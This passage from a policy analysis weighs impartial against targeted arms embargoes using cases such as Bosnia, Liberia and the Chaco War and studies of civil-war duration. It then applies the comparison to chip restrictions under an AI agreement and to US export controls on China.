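The table assumes that the embargo works and that all weapons matter equally, but usually neither is true. According to the Wilson Center's *The Humanitarian Impact of Arms Embargoes* (2008), a summary of a talk by Hogendoorn, embargoes stop sophisticated weapons much better than small arms. An army that already has tanks and artillery benefits most, because its opponent can smuggle in rifles but not anti-tank weapons.

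### Bosnia: one rule and a changing effect

The Security Council imposed its embargo on Yugoslavia through Resolution 713 in September 1991. Bosnia became independent the following spring and war broke out at once. The Bosnian Serbs were better prepared and equipped, and at first the Yugoslav army helped them. They quickly occupied most of the territory they would hold for the next three years, more than 70 per cent of the country.

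This fits Hogendoorn's case of an impartial embargo on unequal forces, but the embargo probably contributed little to the first conquests. Even without it, the Bosnian government could hardly have bought heavy weapons, imported them and trained crews within a few weeks. The embargo mattered more afterwards, when it kept the government from catching up.

Other governments then let the embargo weaken. Hogendoorn writes that the UN ignored growing violations by the Bosnian government and that these violations changed the military balance. In 1994 the US government decided not to object when Croatia asked about Iranian weapons passing through its territory to Bosnia. That November the United States stopped enforcing the embargo against Bosnia. The resolution still bound every republic equally, but in practice the embargo had become closer to partial.

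In July 1994 the Bosnian Serbs rejected a map, drawn up by five outside powers, that offered them 49 per cent of the country. In November 1995, after losing a lot of territory that summer and autumn, they had to accept 49 per cent in the Dayton peace agreement. This supports Hogendoorn's view that a shift in the military balance produces a settlement. Harland (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, instead emphasises a military campaign led by Croatia, the end of disagreements between Europe and the United States, and the groundwork of the UN peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR. Harland testified for the prosecution in several Yugoslav war crimes cases. Croatia was also under the embargo, so its rearmament was another violation that other governments tolerated. The Bosnian government's smuggled weapons were therefore only part of what changed the balance.

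### Liberia: one rule and one-sided enforcement

Charles Taylor's rebels nearly took Liberia's capital, Monrovia, in 1990 and again in 1992, but a West African intervention force, ECOMOG, stopped them both times. In November 1992 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo that applied equally to all the Liberian factions but exempted ECOMOG, so the force fighting Taylor could keep importing weapons.

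Hogendoorn credits the embargo and a stronger ECOMOG with stopping Taylor's second advance. The Wilson Center's summary also lists Taylor among the aggressors whom embargoes strengthened, because he had supply routes that his opponents lacked. Both may be true, since the embargo could have weakened Taylor relative to ECOMOG and strengthened him relative to the other factions.

A stalemate followed, and Taylor won an election in 1997. The war then resumed when two new rebel groups attacked his government. In 2001 the Council tightened the embargo. According to Hogendoorn, other governments enforced it only against Taylor, and he went into exile in 2003, when the rebels were on the outskirts of Monrovia.

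A council can impose an embargo on all sides and then let its members apply it in a way that favors one of them. Nobody then has to make a public finding against the other side or defend the choice, and that side has nowhere to appeal. The result in Liberia may have been good, since the war ended. But Guinea, which supported one of the rebel groups, had its own reasons for wanting Taylor gone, and the rebels shelled a crowded capital in the final weeks.

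### The Chaco War: one embargo, then the other

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, switched from an impartial to a partial embargo during the war that Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco plain from 1932 to 1935. In 1934 about thirty governments stopped selling arms to both. The United States, which was not a League member, banned sales to both that May.

In November 1934 the League's Assembly proposed a settlement. Bolivia accepted it, but Paraguay, whose army was winning, refused. On 16 January 1935 a League committee therefore recommended lifting the embargo on Bolivia and keeping it on Paraguay. The League applied the same rule to both countries, that they should accept the settlement, and blamed Paraguay for breaking it. It did not have to decide who had started the war, which was much harder to establish.

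Even the impartial stage probably hurt Bolivia more than Paraguay. Both countries were landlocked and made few weapons, but Paraguay had captured large amounts of Bolivian equipment and had help from neighbouring Argentina. According to Hogendoorn's table, Bolivia should have gained ground once the embargo covered only Paraguay. The Bolivian front held in early 1935, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire in June. This is weak evidence that the embargo helped Bolivia, because Bolivia's retreat had shortened its supply lines and lengthened Paraguay's, and the ceasefire came less than five months after the committee's recommendation. Paraguay also kept most of the Chaco in the peace treaty of 1938.

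The partial embargo clearly hurt the League's diplomacy. Paraguay gave notice in February 1935 that it was leaving, and a group of American states, including Argentina and the United States, arranged the ceasefire instead. The United States had kept its own embargo on both countries throughout.

### Iran and Iraq: a culprit named in some texts and not others

The war between Iran and Iraq shows how a council can avoid blaming a violator that its own experts have identified, although the Security Council never imposed a mandatory arms embargo in that war. Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Six days later, in Resolution 479, the Council asked both countries to stop using force and did not ask Iraq to withdraw.

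Iran began to report Iraqi chemical attacks, and the UN Secretary-General sent specialists to investigate. Chemical weapons were already illegal to use under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The main UN texts from then until Resolution 612 were:

| Date | Text | On chemical weapons | Names Iraq as the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 1984 | Specialists' report | Confirms mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun in Iran | No |
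| 30 March 1984 | Statement by the Council's president | Condemns the use | No |
| 25 April 1985 | Statement by the Council's president | Condemns the use against Iranian soldiers | No |
| 24 February 1986 | Resolution 582 | Deplores the use | No |
| 12 March 1986 | Specialists' report | Finds that Iraqi forces used them on many occasions | Yes |
| 21 March 1986 | Statement by the Council's president | Condemns the use, citing that finding | Yes |
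| 14 May 1987 | Statement by the Council's president | Repeats that Iraqi forces used them | Yes |
| 20 July 1987 | Resolution 598 | Deplores the use | No |
| 9 May 1988 | Resolution 612 | Condemns the use and expects both sides to refrain | No |

The Council's members agreed to name Iraq in statements, which have little legal force, but during these years they never named it in a resolution on the war. This was probably because several powerful members preferred Iraq to Iran. France and the Soviet Union were selling weapons to Iraq, and from 1983 the United States pressed other governments not to sell them to Iran. Lack of evidence cannot explain the difference, since Resolution 598 came more than a year after the specialists had identified Iraqi forces.

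Iran therefore faced something like a partial embargo, although the Council blamed neither side in its resolutions. By 1988 Iraq had the upper hand, as one would expect from the table, but it also had large loans from the Gulf states and was using poison gas.

In Resolution 612 the Council also asked all governments to strictly control exports to Iran and Iraq of chemicals used to make chemical weapons. Such controls harm an innocent party much less than a ban on rifles or tanks. Iran had no right to use chemical weapons, so it lost only some ordinary trade in chemicals. Equal treatment is easier to justify when an embargo covers weapons that nobody may lawfully use than when it covers weapons an innocent party needs for its defence.

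The Council's statements in 1986 and 1987 named Iraq, but Iraq went on using chemical weapons, including against the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. A resolution naming Iraq might not have protected Iran either. The statements carried no penalty, so the case cannot show what would have happened if the Council had named Iraq and then acted.

### Arguments against treating both sides alike

Tierney (2005), in *Irrelevant Or Malevolent*, makes the broadest case against UN embargoes in civil wars. He argues that governments rarely enforce them, that they seldom change what the fighters want, and that they criminalise the target society and reward suppliers who break the rules. He recommends using impartial embargoes less and reforming partial ones, because enforcing an impartial embargo can shape a war in "unpredictable and immoral ways".

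His two adjectives are compatible because an unevenly enforced embargo can do harm, even though one that nobody enforces should not. Bosnia is surrounded by Croatia and what was then the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, so its government depended on one or the other to let weapons through. Its opponents did not need an enemy's permission to get weapons. The same porous embargo could therefore be nearly irrelevant to one side and a serious handicap to the other.

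Tierney's preference for partial embargoes has a similar weakness. SWP, a German foreign policy research institute, lists the diversion of weapons from official stocks among the recent problems of UN embargoes. If a council bans sales to rebels but not to the government, and soldiers sell their weapons to the rebels or lose them in battle, the permitted sales can end up arming both sides.

A partial embargo on a government can also harm civilians. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, argue that a government may turn to repressing civilians when an embargo weakens its army, although they expect less of this if it can find other suppliers. Such repression could follow whether or not the embargo targets the right party.

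In *The Delusion of Impartial Intervention* (1994), the political scientist Richard Betts objects to a wider idea, that outsiders should keep an intervention both limited and impartial. He accepts the idea for traditional peacekeeping, where all parties have agreed to a ceasefire and outsiders only monitor it. He argues that it becomes destructive when the parties still think they can gain by fighting, because outsiders who do a little for everybody may then keep either side from winning but not make either side stop fighting.

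Bosnia between 1992 and 1995 fits this description well. Liberia fits it less well, because its first war ended in an election in 1997, after a stalemate. Taking sides does not guarantee a quick end. *External interventions and the duration of civil wars* associates interventions that favor one side with longer wars, although it covers outside interventions in general, not only embargoes.

Bosnia's government made a legal case against the embargo. Szasz, who was legal adviser to the international peace conference on the former Yugoslavia, sets out its three arguments:

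- The Council adopted the embargo before Bosnia was a recognised state and had not intended it for Bosnia. This is the weakest argument, because the Council knowingly kept the embargo on all the successor republics.
- The embargo violated the right of self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter calls inherent. The Article preserves that right until the Council has taken the measures "necessary to maintain international peace and security". The Council could answer that an embargo was such a measure, but this was hard to maintain while the Serbs held most of the country.
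- The embargo stopped Bosnia from resisting genocide, which the parties to the Genocide Convention have promised to prevent. This argument looks stronger since the genocide at Srebrenica.

Bosnia twice asked the International Court of Justice in 1993 for orders that would help end the embargo. The Court declined, partly because it could bind only the parties to the case, Bosnia and Yugoslavia, and not the governments applying the embargo. Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed, suggested that the Security Council might unintentionally have made other states supporters of genocide, but the Court never ruled on that point. Bosnia's supporters also took the question to the Council. In June 1993 six members voted to lift the embargo, none voted against and nine abstained, so the motion fell short of the nine votes it needed.

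### Arguments for treating both sides alike

One reason for outsiders to be impartial is that it helps them reach the people they want to help. UNPROFOR's main work in Bosnia was to keep airports open and escort aid convoys, often through territory that Serb forces controlled. A party that expects the UN to support its enemy may well block a convoy. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Brahimi report* points out that peacekeeping is political by definition, which is one reason aid workers worry about being closely associated with it.

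The Bosnian war supports this argument in part. After the Council blamed Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, UNPROFOR kept working in Serb-held areas, although Serb forces often obstructed it. After NATO air strikes in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took several hundred UN personnel hostage. Blame and economic sanctions alone did not end UNPROFOR's access, but military force clearly endangered it. There is less evidence about how the Serbs would have responded to a partial embargo.

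Szasz reports that Britain, France and other governments that had sent peacekeepers might have withdrawn their troops if lifting the embargo had led to heavier fighting. Russia also hinted that it might respond by ignoring the embargo on Yugoslavia, so lifting the embargo on Bosnia might have armed both sides. Weapons for Bosnia would still have needed to cross Croatia or Yugoslavia.

Another argument for equal treatment is that it preserves a mediator's credibility. The Quincy Institute's *The U.S. Is Not an Indispensable Peacemaker* (2023) contends that American influence once depended on being seen as an honest broker, and gives the 1978 Camp David Accords between Israel and Egypt as an example. But the United States was Israel's main arms supplier at the time, and it had bombed one of the parties shortly before the Dayton talks. Both cases suggest that a mediator can favour one side and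 still succeed if it has enough influence over the others. Paraguay's departure from the League is better evidence for the Quincy Institute's view, since the League had little influence and lost its role as mediator after aiming the embargo at one side. Paraguay had already rejected the League's settlement, so the embargo was probably not the only cause.

The danger of blaming the wrong party gives a council good reason to hesitate, as the American accusation about yellow rain shows. But an impartial embargo is certain to harm an innocent party, though less than an embargo on that party alone would. Suppose that an embargo on both sides does the innocent side 30 units of harm, and an embargo on the innocent side alone does it 100. If the council is *p* sure that it has identified the aggressor, embargoing only that side does the innocent side an expected harm of 100 × (1 − *p*), which is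 less than 30 only when *p* is above 70 per cent. The threshold is lower when the innocent side is weaker and an impartial embargo harms it more. If that harm is 45, *p* need only be above 55 per cent. The calculation counts only harm to an innocent party, and in some civil wars, such as Liberia's, it is hard to identify an innocent party among the fighters.

Finally, more weapons may mean more killing. Everett (2007), in *International law, Arms embargoes and the United Nations security council*, cites a battle in Mogadishu in December 1996 that ended because the militias ran out of ammunition. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002), in *Sanctions Sans Commitment*, add that an embargo need not stop every weapon, as long as it makes weapons too expensive. Hogendoorn's counterexample is the Rwandan genocide, in which killers armed largely with machetes murdered more than 800,000 people. An embargo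 might shorten a battle between armed groups, as in Mogadishu, but do nothing about a massacre of civilians, as in Rwanda, or leave the victims less able to resist.

European governments applied the argument to Bosnia. According to *Evening the Balkans Odds*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times editorial, they thought arming the Bosnians could not defeat the Serbs but could spread and prolong the war. The editorial argued that better-armed opponents might deter Serbia and persuade it to negotiate. The war ended within about two years, after the balance had shifted, so the Europeans were too pessimistic about what a shift could achieve, but they were right that it would be violent. Croatia's offensive in August 1995 drove well over 100,000 Serbs from their homes, most of whom had no part in choosing the war.

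## Whether impartial embargoes prolong wars

Hogendoorn predicts that an impartial embargo on two equal forces will prolong their war. Researchers have studied how embargoes, sanctions and outside intervention relate to the length of past civil wars, but hardly any have compared impartial embargoes with partial ones. Their most relevant finding is that arms embargoes make it harder for either side to win, but a war that nobody can win may either end in a deal or continue.

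### Measuring the length of wars

Some wars are still going on when the data end, so a simple average of war lengths is misleading. Leaving these wars out removes many of the longest ones, and treating them as finished understates their length. Researchers therefore use hazard models, which estimate the chance that a war still under way ends in the next period. These models count an unfinished war in every period through which it was observed to continue.

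Suppose wars have a 5 per cent chance of ending each month. Then 54 per cent last more than a year, and the average war lasts 20 months. If an embargo cut the monthly chance to 3 per cent, 69 per cent would last more than a year, and the average would rise to 33 months. In real wars, the chance of an ending changes over time. The Cox model, a common type of hazard model, allows for this and estimates only how much a factor such as an embargo multiplies that chance.

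### When a party prefers to fight on

Escribà-Folch (2010), in *Economic sanctions and the duration of civil conflicts*, explains a party's decision with a short formula for the value of continuing to fight:

*F* = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *C*

Here *p* is the party's estimate of its chance of winning, *V* is the value of victory, *D* is the value of defeat, and *C* is the expected cost of the fighting. The party fights on unless a settlement would be worth more to it than *F*. It gives up without a settlement if *C* exceeds the expected value of the war's outcome, *pV* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

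Suppose victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth nothing, and each side will lose 10 by continuing to fight. If both sides think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, continuing is worth 50 to each, and no division of the 100 gives both more than that. They cannot both be right. If the weaker side learns that its real chance is 40 per cent, continuing is worth only 30 to it, and any deal that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 would suit both.

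Sanctions could shorten a war by bringing the two sides' estimates of *p* closer to the truth, lowering *V* (for example, by making captured diamond mines less profitable), or raising *C*. An arms embargo mainly affects *p* and *C*. If an impartial embargo raised *C* from 10 to 20 for each of the two optimistic sides, continuing the war would be worth 40 to each, so they could agree on an equal split. The formula therefore gives no general reason to expect impartial embargoes to prolong wars.

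It also shows how a partial embargo could backfire. Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 100, each thinks its chance of winning is 50 per cent, and the fighting would cost each 10, so both would gain from an equal split. A council then embargoes one side. That side expects to smuggle in most of what it needs and puts its chance at 40 per cent, but its opponent expects the embargo to work and puts its own chance at 80 per cent. Continuing to fight is now worth 30 to the embargoed side and 70 to its opponent, which leaves no room for a deal. The embargo could still end the war if it made the embargoed side give up.

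### Hogendoorn's fourteen months

Hogendoorn also tested embargoes statistically, using 125 civil conflicts since the Second World War. According to the Wilson Center, conflicts under an arms embargo lasted on average 70 per cent, or about fourteen months, longer than the others. He had not yet published the research when he presented it in November 2008.

The two figures imply that wars lasted an average of 20 months without an embargo and 34 months with one, which is short for civil wars. Escribà-Folch's data cover an average of at least seven and a half years per war, so probably either he and Hogendoorn defined wars differently or Hogendoorn's averages came from a statistical model rather than a simple count.

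The result compares wars that had an embargo with wars that had none. It is very weak evidence about the choice between impartial and partial embargoes. Only two of the eleven UN embargoes meant to end or limit fighting were partial, so a single unusual war could decide a comparison between the two types. All eleven also date from 1990 or later, whereas many of the 125 conflicts took place during the Cold War, when outside powers behaved differently.

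Part of the fourteen months may reflect how slowly the Security Council acts. Hogendoorn said that the Council generally takes more than a year after a conflict breaks out to decide what to do, so a war that ends quickly rarely gets an embargo. Suppose that embargoes have no effect, that every war has a 5 per cent chance of ending each month, and that the Council embargoes only a few wars, all of which have already lasted a year. Wars in general will last 20 months on average, but the embargoed wars will last 32, because they have an average of 20 months to go after the first twelve. The embargoed wars will be 60 per cent longer even though the embargoes did nothing.

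The Council may also embargo wars that would have been long anyway. Suppose difficult wars last 40 months and easy ones 15, and that four-fifths of embargoed wars are difficult but only one-fifth of the others. The embargoed wars will then average 35 months and the others 20, a gap of 75 per cent, again without any effect from the embargoes.

A hazard model can account for the delay by comparing an embargoed war in its third year only with other wars that have reached their third year. It can account for difficulty only if researchers can measure what makes a war difficult. Hogendoorn may have done both in his doctoral research, but the 70 per cent figure alone does not show whether he did, so it is weak evidence that embargoes prolong wars.

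### Economic sanctions and arms embargoes

Escribà-Folch studied 87 civil wars in 63 countries between 1959 and 1999. For each year, he recorded whether a war ended and whether the country was under sanctions, and he controlled for factors including population, income, natural resources, army size, smuggling by rebels and foreign military intervention. Sanctions were associated with shorter wars. A country under economic sanctions had a yearly chance of peace 4.4 percentage points higher than a similar country without them. The chance rose from 3.8 per cent after one year of sanctions to 5.7 per cent after five.

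A total economic embargo raised the yearly chance that a war ended by 30 percentage points. Trade restrictions raised it by 7.5 points, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Escribà-Folch found that multilateral arms embargoes had no statistically significant effect on the length of wars. The central estimate, which is close to Hogendoorn's result, is that an embargo roughly halved the odds of a war ending in a given year. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one-fifteenth of the normal odds to more than four times those odds, so the data are compatible with embargoes greatly prolonging wars or greatly shortening them.

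Of the 66 wars in Escribà-Folch's sample that had finished by 1999, 49 ended in a military victory and 17 in a negotiated settlement. Arms embargoes cut the odds of a military victory, compared with the war continuing, by about three-quarters. They seemed to multiply the odds of a settlement by more than five, though this result also narrowly missed statistical significance.

Whether an embargo prolongs a war then depends on how the war would otherwise have ended. The table applies his estimates to two invented wars, each with a 9 per cent chance of ending in a given year.

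| Yearly chance of ending without an embargo | With an embargo, if it helps settlement as much as he estimates | With an embargo, if it has no effect on settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 8% by victory, 1% by settlement | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 6% by victory, 3% by settlement | 16.5% | 4.6% |

If embargoes help settlement as much as he estimates, the same embargo slightly prolongs the first war and greatly shortens the second. If they don't help settlement, it prolongs both. The effect on settlement therefore matters most, and it is the less reliable of his two estimates.

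Escribà-Folch warns that these estimates are sensitive to the size of his sample. Seventeen settlements are very few for a model with twenty explanatory variables. In the model, a total economic embargo multiplies the odds of a settlement by more than 400, which is hard to believe and probably comes from a handful of cases. The finding about military victory is more reliable because it draws on more wars.

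He compared sanctions imposed by international institutions with those imposed by single countries or small groups of them, but he didn't separate impartial from partial arms embargoes. Sanctions from an institution to which the target belonged raised the yearly chance of a settlement from 0.08 to 2.4 per cent. Sanctions outside institutions raised the yearly chance of a military victory from 2.3 to 7.4 per cent. He suggests that when an institution is involved, the parties learn that somebody may guarantee a deal, whereas governments acting alone may favour one side. If he is right, this is indirect evidence that wars end by victory under one-sided pressure and by agreement under more neutral pressure. But the institution could also have embargoed only one side, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

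A war that sanctions help shorten can still last many years. One of his examples of sanctions that helped is Rhodesia, where the UN began restricting trade in 1966 and the white minority government accepted a peace agreement in 1979.

*United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, 2007), a joint report with Uppsala University researchers, covers the 27 mandatory embargoes that the Security Council imposed or substantially changed between 1990 and 2006, but does not compare them with wars that had no embargo. Sixteen of the embargoes aimed at a peaceful settlement of a war, and for those the researchers checked each year whether the parties were carrying out peace agreements and fighting less. Across all 27 embargoes, the target's behaviour improved in only a quarter of the yearly observations. UN peacekeepers were present in 17 cases and seem to have helped in many of them,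 so it is hard to credit the embargo alone for the improvement.

### What "neutral" means in studies of intervention

Most statistical research on how outsiders affect the length of wars is about intervention, meaning sending troops, weapons or money. Some of it compares neutral intervention with support for one side, which looks like the comparison needed in the embargo debate.

In the most cited study, *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (2002), Regan applied a hazard model to monthly data on 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which had outside interventions. He concluded that interventions tend to prolong wars.

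His abstract contradicts itself on neutrality. One sentence states that bias towards the government or the opposition is the only feature of an intervention that *reduces* the chance of the conflict ending in the next month. The next sentence concludes that neutral interventions are less effective than biased ones. These can't both be true if an effective intervention is one that ends a war.

Potter and Scott (2010), in *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict*, describe Regan's results in more detail. Early intervention for the government had no statistically detectable effect on the length of a war, intervention for the opposition prolonged it slightly, and neutral intervention also prolonged it. These results fit the conclusion of his abstract better than the sentence before it, since at least one kind of biased intervention did less harm than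 a neutral one. But replacing "reduces" with "increases" would not repair the abstract, because support for the opposition did not shorten wars. The safest reading is that Regan found no kind of intervention that reliably shortened wars, and thought that neutral ones did worst. Judging whether the difference between neutral and biased interventions is larger than chance would produce requires the estimates in his tables rather than the abstract.

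Escribà-Folch's review of earlier research includes two studies with similar findings. *Killing Time* (2000), by Balch-Lindsay and Enterline, found that biased interventions prolonged civil wars and that balanced interventions led to extremely long ones. Their later study with Joyce, *Third-party intervention and the civil war process* (2008), examined 213 wars between 1816 and 1997. It found that support for one side shortened the time until that side won but made a negotiated settlement less likely.

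Studies of other samples reached different results. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom studied 55 wars between 1960 and 2000 and found that only military intervention on the rebels' side shortened them. Mason, Weingarten and Fett studied 57 wars and found that intervention made a settlement less likely at first but more likely as a war went on. DeRouen and Sobek found that UN interventions made a treaty or truce more likely and a victory by either side less likely. Escribà-Folch found a similar result for arms embargoes.

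The newest study, *UN Peacekeeping Stance and Civil Conflict Duration* (Pan 2026), applied a Cox model to 210 civil conflicts between 1946 and 2015. Neutral UN involvement was associated with shorter wars, and involvement that leaned towards the government or the rebels generally with longer ones. Pan argues that a neutral UN can carry credible information between the parties, while unequal pressure disrupts the balance between them and makes it harder for them to communicate. The study is a master's thesis at Duke University that has passed a university examination but not a journal's peer review, so it deserves less weight than the published studies until others have checked it.

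These researchers use "neutral" for quite different things:

| Work | What counts as neutral | Link to the length of wars |
|---|---|---|
| Hogendoorn | A ban on weapons for every side | Longer if the forces are equal, according to his theory |
| Regan | Intervention on both sides | Longer |
| Balch-Lindsay and Enterline | Balanced intervention | Extremely long |
| Pan | UN involvement without unequal pressure on the parties | Shorter |

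Outsiders who support both sides give them the means to keep fighting, which lowers *C* in Escribà-Folch's formula. An impartial embargo is meant to raise *C*. Evidence that balanced support prolongs wars therefore reveals little about the effects of an impartial embargo, and might even suggest that withholding support from both sides would shorten wars.

Pan's idea of neutrality is closer to an impartial embargo, but it comes from Security Council resolutions in general, and an embargo would be only one part of what the Council did in a war. Pan also defines a stance as pressure that the UN applies after observing how the parties behave on the battlefield. The UN would then take sides mainly in wars where a party was behaving especially badly, and that behavior may itself make those wars last longer. Neutral involvement may cluster in wars whose parties were already close to a deal. The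 Cox model can correct for these differences only as far as its control variables capture them.

### Outsiders choose their wars

*Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (Powell 2017) models how an outsider decides whether to take sides. In a war of attrition, two sides bear losses until one gives up, and neither knows how long the other can last. The outsider cares which of them wins and, if it takes sides, also prefers to be on the winning side. While the fighting lasts, it steadily gains, for example from arms sales, or steadily loses, for example from the arrival of refugees.

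Suppose the war costs a neighbour 3 a month, and that taking sides would cost it 20 but shorten the war by ten months. Intervening would save the neighbour 30, so it intervenes. A government that earns 1 a month from the war would lose 30 by intervening, 20 in spending and 10 in profit, so it would intervene only if it cared a lot about who won. An outsider may therefore stay neutral because it gains from a long war, whatever its view of fairness.

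Outsiders' wish to be on the winning side also complicates the statistics. If outsiders tend to join a side that is about to win, that side will win soon afterwards even if they contribute nothing. Supporting one side would then look effective at ending wars, and neutrality would look ineffective because outsiders chose it when neither side was about to win.

Elbadawi and Sambanis, in *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, tried to separate the effect of an intervention from the reasons for it. They first predicted which wars would attract outsiders, then related the predicted intervention to the length of the war. High casualties made intervention more likely, and ethnic divisions made it less likely. Wars with a higher predicted chance of intervention lasted longer. Potter and Scott think highly of this approach, but it works only if some factor affects the chance of intervention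 without affecting the war's length in any other way. Casualties probably do affect the length in other ways. In Escribà-Folch's data, wars with more deaths per year tended to end slightly sooner.

Gilligan and Sergenti instead matched wars with UN involvement to similar wars without it. According to Potter and Scott, they found that the UN improved the chance that peace would last after a war but did not help end ongoing wars. This is hard to reconcile with Pan's result, unless neutral involvement shortens wars and biased involvement prolongs them by about as much. Matching also does not account for anything the researchers could not observe, such as the leaders' private willingness to make a deal.

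Selection effects can hide a benefit of sanctions as well as a harm. A party that fears sanctions may give way when threatened, so governments may end up imposing them on the most stubborn parties. Escribà-Folch tested for this and found that wars ended earlier when sanctions were threatened but not imposed, but he had too few cases for a significant result. Fruchart and colleagues found few signs that threats of arms embargoes work. Only two of 21 threats between 1990 and 2006 seem to have succeeded. Few targets had reason to take the threats seriously, and in nine cases at least one permanent member of the Security Council gave the target military support after the threat.

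In his University of Munich doctoral dissertation, *Governments' and rebel groups' armaments and their impact on civil conflict*, Mehltretter (2025) adapted Powell's model to weapons. In his version, the more unequal the two sides are, the sooner the war ends. Rebels are almost always weaker than the government, so arming the government should shorten a war if the weapons are useful where the fighting takes place. Mehltretter tested this with a version of the Cox model designed to separate the effect of arms imports from governments' reasons for importing arms. He found that major weapons such as tanks and aircraft shortened wars mainly when governments fought weaker rebels far from the capital.

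By stopping those imports, an impartial embargo could well prolong such wars. But if the government already has a large arsenal, an embargo can preserve or increase its advantage, as in Hogendoorn's table. Mehltretter's model would then predict a shorter war. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what weapons both sides have. Mehltretter and his colleagues searched for evidence on the weapons of 345 rebel groups that fought between 1991 and 2018, and found no evidence for 75 of them.

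### Weapons that get through

All of this assumes that an embargo changes what reaches the battlefield. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) examines arms imports between 1960 and 2018 for signs of evasion. It compares countries bordering a state at war under a mandatory UN or European Union embargo with countries bordering a state at war without one, to control for the fact that any nearby war may lead a government to buy weapons. It also controls for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

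Countries next to an embargoed war imported over 70 per cent more major weapons than the comparison would predict. The embargoed states imported less, so the embargoes had some effect. Bove and Böhmelt tracked individual exporters and found that those that sold less to the embargoed state sold more to its neighbours.

Smuggling would explain this pattern, but Bove and Böhmelt have no direct evidence of weapons crossing the border. The neighbours might have armed themselves because an embargo made them fear that the war would spread. The researchers found them no more likely than others to go to war with another state, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out. Exporters might also have looked for new customers after losing one. The effect was smaller in neighbours with a high international standing, which fits smuggling quite well, since those governments have more to lose if caught.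 A 70 per cent rise in imports doesn't show how many of the extra weapons went over the border, and it may be a small quantity in a country that normally buys little.

Fruchart and colleagues describe other routes. In the wars they studied, most of the illegal supply seems to have been small arms and ammunition, often from surplus stocks in Europe, which brokers and corrupt officials moved with forged or altered papers. After seizures of such shipments in parts of West Africa, the fighters' behaviour improved for a while, but fighting resumed once new supplies arrived. Some targets hardly needed imports. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, for example, made its own weapons and had enough left over to supply other embargoed parties.

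If both sides can easily evade an embargo, it will have little effect on the length of the war, and a researcher may conclude that embargoes are harmless even though a strictly enforced one might prolong a war considerably. If only one side can evade it, an embargo that is impartial on paper becomes partial in practice, as happened in Bosnia. Bove and Böhmelt point out that neighbours often have an interest in who wins, so leakage will seldom help both sides equally. Reclassifying two of Hogendoorn's nine impartial embargoes as partial would double the partial group from two to four.

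### Longer wars and deadlier wars

A longer war is not necessarily deadlier. An embargo that makes a war 70 per cent longer still saves lives if it cuts monthly deaths by more than 41 per cent. For example, a war that killed 500 people a month for 20 months would kill 10,000 in all. An embargo that extended it to 34 months would save lives if fewer than about 294 people died each month. Bove and Böhmelt expect embargoes to make fighting less intense, citing Hultman and Peksen (2017).

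A simple war of attrition shows why the two effects might go together. Suppose each side values victory at 100 and loses 2 a month while it fights. In the textbook model, which leaves out Powell's third party and his uncertainty about the opponent, each side gives up at a rate that makes the other indifferent between quitting and fighting on. Here that rate is 2 per cent a month, so the war has about a 4 per cent chance of ending each month. It lasts 25 months on average, and each side loses an average of 50. If an impartial embargo halves the monthly losses, it also halves the rate at which each side gives up. The war then lasts 50 months on average, and each side still loses an average of 50.

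The embargo in this example doubles the length of the war without changing the fighters' total losses. Potter and Scott describe a different model, by Chang, Potter and Sanders, which also predicts that more destructive conflicts end sooner. Neither calculation covers harm that depends mainly on how long a war lasts. In a longer war, people who have fled their homes stay away longer and children miss more years of school, even if fewer soldiers die each month.

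Mehltretter reports that government arms imports can reduce the total number of people who die before a conflict ends, presumably because the conflict ends sooner. An embargo on a government that would otherwise win quickly could therefore make its war both longer and deadlier. His result does not cover what the government does after it wins. It also counts deaths in the conflict, so it may leave out the repression of civilians that Jadoon and Early warn about and understate the harm an embargo does.

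## Equal or targeted restrictions in an AI agreement

A council that responds to an AI violation would mostly restrict chips, much as the Security Council restricts weapons. It could stop everyone from getting more chips, or only a chosen target. The council can target restrictions more precisely when the Verifier has found out more. However, the United States imposed the largest restriction now in force, the one on China, without anyone having found a violation.

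### Measures and the attribution they need

Chip export controls stop companies from selling chips to a country or its firms. A halt on new chips stops every member from adding any. A pause switches off the chips in one named cluster. Members can also withdraw shared benefits, such as the right to buy chips, rent them across borders or use other members' models.

| Measure | What the Verifier has to know first | Who suffers if it is wrong |
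|---|---|---|
| Halt on new chips for all | That somebody probably broke a rule, or nothing if the halt is a precaution | Every member that planned to add chips |
| Pause of a named cluster | Which site did the work | The site's operator and its other customers |
| Withdrawal of benefits from a company | Which organisation ordered the work | That company |
| Export controls on a state, as a penalty | Which state is responsible | The state's whole economy |

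If the Verifier knows neither the site nor the culprit, only the halt is available, and it does little about the violation. At the speeds assumed in the invented case, a state with a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, and it would keep those chips under a halt. The halt limits how fast forbidden runs can grow, whereas a pause can stop a run in progress.

Export controls require attributing a violation only when a council imposes them as a penalty. A government can also impose them on a rival as a standing policy, based on what it fears the rival will do.

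### The American controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump relaxed some controls in 2025, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). That December he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue.

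The controls covered chip sales but left a gap for rentals. Chinese companies could legally use the same chips remotely in data centres outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

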